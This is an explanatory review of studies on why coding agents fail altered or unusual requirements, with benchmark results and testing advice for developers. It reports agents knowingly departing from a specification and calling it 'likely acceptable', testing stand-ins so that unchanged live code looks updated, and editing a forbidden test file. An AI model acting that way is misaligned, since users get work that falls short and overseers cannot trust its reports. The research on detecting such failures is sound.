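The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts dictionaries into objects. A new method, `refine`, had to repair the fields that failed to convert "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had converted correctly. An agent running DeepSeek V4 Flash first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields. It then noticed that a failed field with no new data would lose its original error message, which the task didn't ask it to keep. To keep the message, it merged all the new data into the original input, which could overwrite fields that had already converted correctly. It described this plan as "arguably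 not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests.

This is a reasoned departure, because the record contains both the correct plan and the reason for dropping it. Habit may still have contributed, since merging two dictionaries so that the newer values win is very common in Python, and the agent later called merging the "simplest implementation". A paired test could compare requests that allow overwriting with requests that prohibit it. If the agent wrote the same merge for both, and gave a different excuse each time overwriting was prohibited, habit would explain the merge better than the stated reasons.

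Just before the agent writes code, Wang and Zhang's remedy, Satisfix, interrupts it with a message written as if from the task's maintainers, asking where it plans to depart from the description and why. Satisfix then sends a second message explaining that the maintainers didn't send the first one and that the task hasn't changed. The agent then has to list the alternatives, check each choice against the description and finish the work.

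On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, this raised GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 44.3% to 50.2%, averaged over four runs. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B gained 3.8 and 5.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, five models each solved two to six more tasks.

The pretence that the model is advising the maintainers seems to matter. When Wang and Zhang asked GPT-5.6-Luna the same question directly, it solved 43.4% of the tasks, the same as with no intervention. But that was a single run, and results for the same setup varied by about three points between runs.

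It's harder to tell how common satisficing is. GPT-5.6-Luna's reports described it in 61 of the 113 tasks, and DeepSeek's in 105. These counts include cases in which the agent was still undecided. Two other models did the classification, and a person checked only the cases where they disagreed. Nobody checked whether the final code broke the requirement.

Without the intervention, GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate was 47.1% on the 61 tasks with such a report and 40.9% on the other 52, so a report doesn't predict failure. The intervention raised the success rate by 8.6 points on those 61 tasks but by only 1.4 points on the rest, so reconsidering the reported choices probably did help.

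### Instructions that the user has withdrawn

Users also change their minds, and the old instruction stays in the conversation. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents act on the requirements still in force. It used five tasks from real projects, with several conversations for each that all lead to the same final requirements. One conversation states the requirements once. The others repeat them, spread them over several messages, replace an earlier rule, or cancel a temporary one. The agent always starts from the same code and sees the whole conversation first.

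One task, from the Tracecat project, resembles the example above. A missing required secret must raise an error, while a missing optional one returns a default or None. In one pair of runs, the agent succeeded when the request stated both rules directly. When the conversation began with a request for the old behaviour and a later request replaced it, the agent kept the old behaviour and failed the test for a missing required secret.

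Wu and colleagues ran seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, in two agent programs. The average success rate was almost the same for the direct request (78.8%) and the four other conversations (78.7%). But in 35 of the 100 cases with complete results where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the other conversations.

The 35 cases sound worse than they are, because the agent had four more chances to fail in each case. The 400 additional runs produced 51 failures, or about 13%. If failures occurred at random at that rate, about 42 of the 100 cases would contain at least one. A fair comparison would repeat the direct request four more times, but Wu and colleagues don't report how often an agent fails when it gets the same request again.

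Withdrawn instructions don't seem to be the main cause either. The agents failed in 19 cases when the conversation only repeated the requirements, compared with 8 when it replaced a rule and 13 when it cancelled one. The Tracecat failure looks like an agent following an instruction that no longer applied, but most of the 35 cases can't confidently be explained that way. The cases are even weaker evidence of a general habit, since the same agent had avoided the mistake at least once. Wu and colleagues also say their results don't identify a mechanism.

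### New requests and failed repairs

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 12 models on 61 longer tasks, each of which begins with a rough request and adds requirements in stages. At every stage, tests check the new behaviour, all the earlier requirements and the features that already worked. If the agent fails a stage, it gets a report of the fault and up to two chances to correct it.

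When a request contained information the agent couldn't have known before, it implemented the new behaviour on its first response in 77.3% of cases. But of the stages that failed at first and received a report, only 15.4% were completely correct after two revisions. Even when an agent repaired one requirement, another was still unmet 20.9% of the time. Of the requirements that had passed, 11.4% failed a later check.

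The 15.4% doesn't measure how often an agent will fix one unusual requirement when a user points it out, because a stage counts as repaired only if everything requested so far works, and stages that fail at first are likely to be the harder ones.

These figures provide little evidence about reversion. Each request adds requirements without reversing earlier ones, so the old solution never becomes wrong in the way it does in an altered problem. The 11.4% of later failures could have occurred because an agent lost track of an earlier requirement, or because it remembered the requirement but broke the code by accident. Repeating all the requirements with each request should reduce the first kind of failure much more than the second.

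Feng and colleagues also describe a fault that could easily be mistaken for reversion. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent hadn't tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a stand-in. For example, an agent may write a new merging routine that passes its own test while the live service still runs the old one. To a user, the program behaves exactly as before, although the agent wrote the new code. This can't happen in a single-function exercise, because the tests call the function directly.

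GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, completed 59.0% of the tasks when it got all the requirements at once, 68.9% when it got them in stages, and 72.1% when it also got fault reports. Even with fault reports, a current model left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished. The staged requests gave it more turns to work in, so its higher score doesn't show that requirements are easier to follow one at a time.

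### A change in the middle of the work

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the published method closest to the paired test. The researchers start an agent on a task, save its exact state, and run it twice from that point, once with no change and once with an update. Both runs share the same history, so a failure before the split can't explain a difference between them, although chance still can.

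Success rates fell for all 17 systems. GPT-6 Astra dropped from 67.4% to 24.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 62.0% to 18.3%. These are averages over 120 scenarios, only 30 of which reveal a new constraint, deliver corrective feedback or revise the goal. The rest change something other than a requirement, such as a colleague's code, a running process or a login session.

Huang and colleagues describe six of those 30 in detail, all with GPT-5.6 Sol. In three of them, the agent also failed without the update, so those failures can't be attributed to it. One of the three is a task from SymPy, a mathematics library. The agent never made the query that would have shown it the new requirement, so it can't be said to have ignored that requirement.

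In the other three cases, the agent succeeded without the update and failed with it:

- In Django, a web framework, the agent looked up the new constraint and passed the task's tests. It also extended a related feature beyond what the constraint called for, and a check on behaviour it should have preserved failed.
- In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, it put a new item in the requested position but edited a test file that it wasn't allowed to touch.
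- In Fluentd, which collects log data, a reviewer asked for quieter messages about closed connections. A delivery with missing confirmation data still had to count as failed. The agent's code returned nil (Ruby's word for "nothing") in that case.

Only the Fluentd case resembles reversion. Returning nil for missing data is common practice, as is returning a default for a missing secret. But the agent may instead have lost track of the older rule while working on the new one. Giving it both rules at once in a new session would help distinguish these explanations. If it still returned nil, reversion to common practice would be the better explanation.

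The scoring is so strict that the code in the scikit-learn case counted as a failure even though it did what the reviewer asked. The drop from 67.4% to 24.8% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-6 Astra implements the wrong behaviour.

Old context does appear to interfere, though. With five of the systems, the researchers added a notice of the change, then added a fresh view of the current state, then removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the share of cases solved both with and without the update by 6 to 9 percentage points, and in four systems removing the old conversation helped most. SpecPath found no average benefit from a clean request, perhaps because its agents hadn't yet started work on an earlier plan.

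### Telling the causes apart

The final code often looks the same whichever way an agent arrived at it. To separate the causes, a researcher can change one thing and run the task again several times:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| General habit | State the requirement once, in a new session, with no similar code in the repository | The conventional behaviour still appears |
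| Existing code | Rewrite the old examples in the repository | The agent follows the new examples |
| Withdrawn instruction | Delete the withdrawn message | The old behaviour becomes rare |
| Forgotten requirement | Repeat it just before the agent writes code | The failure becomes rare |
| Reasoned departure | Add a sentence that rules out the agent's stated reason | The failure becomes rare |
| Unconnected code | Call the new function directly | The new behaviour appears |

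An agent's written reasoning can help narrow down why it didn't follow a requirement before anyone runs another test. If the requirement appears in the plan and then disappears, that suggests the agent forgot it, while an explicit argument against the requirement suggests the agent deliberately departed from it. If the requirement never appears, the agent may have missed it or acted from habit. None of these studies reports how often each cause occurs, so there is still no rate at which agents revert to the familiar solution.

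### Do short exercises exaggerate the problem?

Most of the evidence on altered problems comes from short exercises, where a single sentence may be the only sign of a requirement. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compared HumanEval, whose descriptions average 231 characters, with 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, which also list limits, describe the input format and give several worked examples. The researchers made the wording vaguer, removed one constraint or added formatting errors, and kept the original tests.

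Removing a constraint lowered the average score of ten models by 11.8 points on HumanEval but by only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording lowered it by 7.1 and 0.2 points, respectively. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to LiveCodeBench's contest problems, which often give the same information in more than one place.

However, part of the contrast comes from the models' low starting scores. Several of the ten solved fewer than 20% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so their scores had little room to fall. The two strongest models tested allow a fairer comparison. When a constraint disappeared, GPT-5 mini lost 10% of its HumanEval score and 8% of its LiveCodeBench score, while Claude Sonnet 4 lost 10% and 3%. Both models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

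In the study, rewording the HumanEval descriptions hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4's score, but also making the function names vaguer lowered it from 96.3% to 89.0%. The familiar names may have helped the model recall solutions, although vaguer names also give less information about the task.

On LiveCodeBench, models solved some problems correctly only after researchers made the problem descriptions worse. In one problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. Claude Sonnet 4 subtracted the longest single road from twice the total length, instead of the longest path. After the researchers deleted the limit on road lengths, the model used the right formula. They argue that such details can trigger memorized but unsuitable solutions.

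That may be true of individual problems, but the totals can be explained without it. With vaguer wording, the average model gained 41 problems and lost 43, roughly what random changes would produce. The researchers also point to 69 problems that improved for at least two models, but about 58 would have done so if each model's gains had fallen on random problems. When a constraint was removed, 27 problems improved for at least two models, compared with about 32 expected by chance.

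When a requirement is altered, the effect of a longer description depends on how much of the description matches the change. If the examples and the list of limits all reflect it, the model gets several reminders. If someone changes only one sentence, most of the text still describes the old task. Repositories are often like this because their code, tests and documentation predate the request. Short exercises probably exaggerate how much a missing phrase matters, but they may underestimate how much the old behaviour influences the model in a real project.

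### What a developer can check

A developer who has asked for something unusual knows exactly what is unusual about it, and can write a discriminating test from that sentence before the agent starts. For the secrets example, two short tests are enough to catch all three wrong programs in the table:

```python
def test_missing_prod_secret_raises():
    with pytest.raises(SecretNotFoundError):
        get_secret({}, "prod_key", default="x")

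def test_other_missing_secret_returns_default():
    assert get_secret({}, "test_key", default="x") == "x"
```

The first test catches reversion to the familiar solution and partial adaptation, and the second catches overcorrection. The expected results should come from the request, not from the agent. On SWE-bench Verified, tests added by agents caught 68% of deliberately inserted bugs, compared with 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

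The test itself is also worth checking. Wu and colleagues did this for SpecPath by writing patches that broke one requirement and kept the others, then checking that the matching test failed. Here, the developer can run the first test on the ordinary one-line function. If the test passes, it can't detect a reversion. Another test should start the application as a user would, with a production secret missing, in case the new function works but nothing calls it.

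The tests cover only the inputs someone thought of, so the developer should also find the line in the patch that raises the error and check that its condition matches the request. A search for the error's name will show whether any other code catches it and supplies a default. Any change outside the expected lines needs a reason, and the agent can't reliably judge whether it has one. When researchers asked agents to audit their own patches, the agents found only 36% of the unneeded code.
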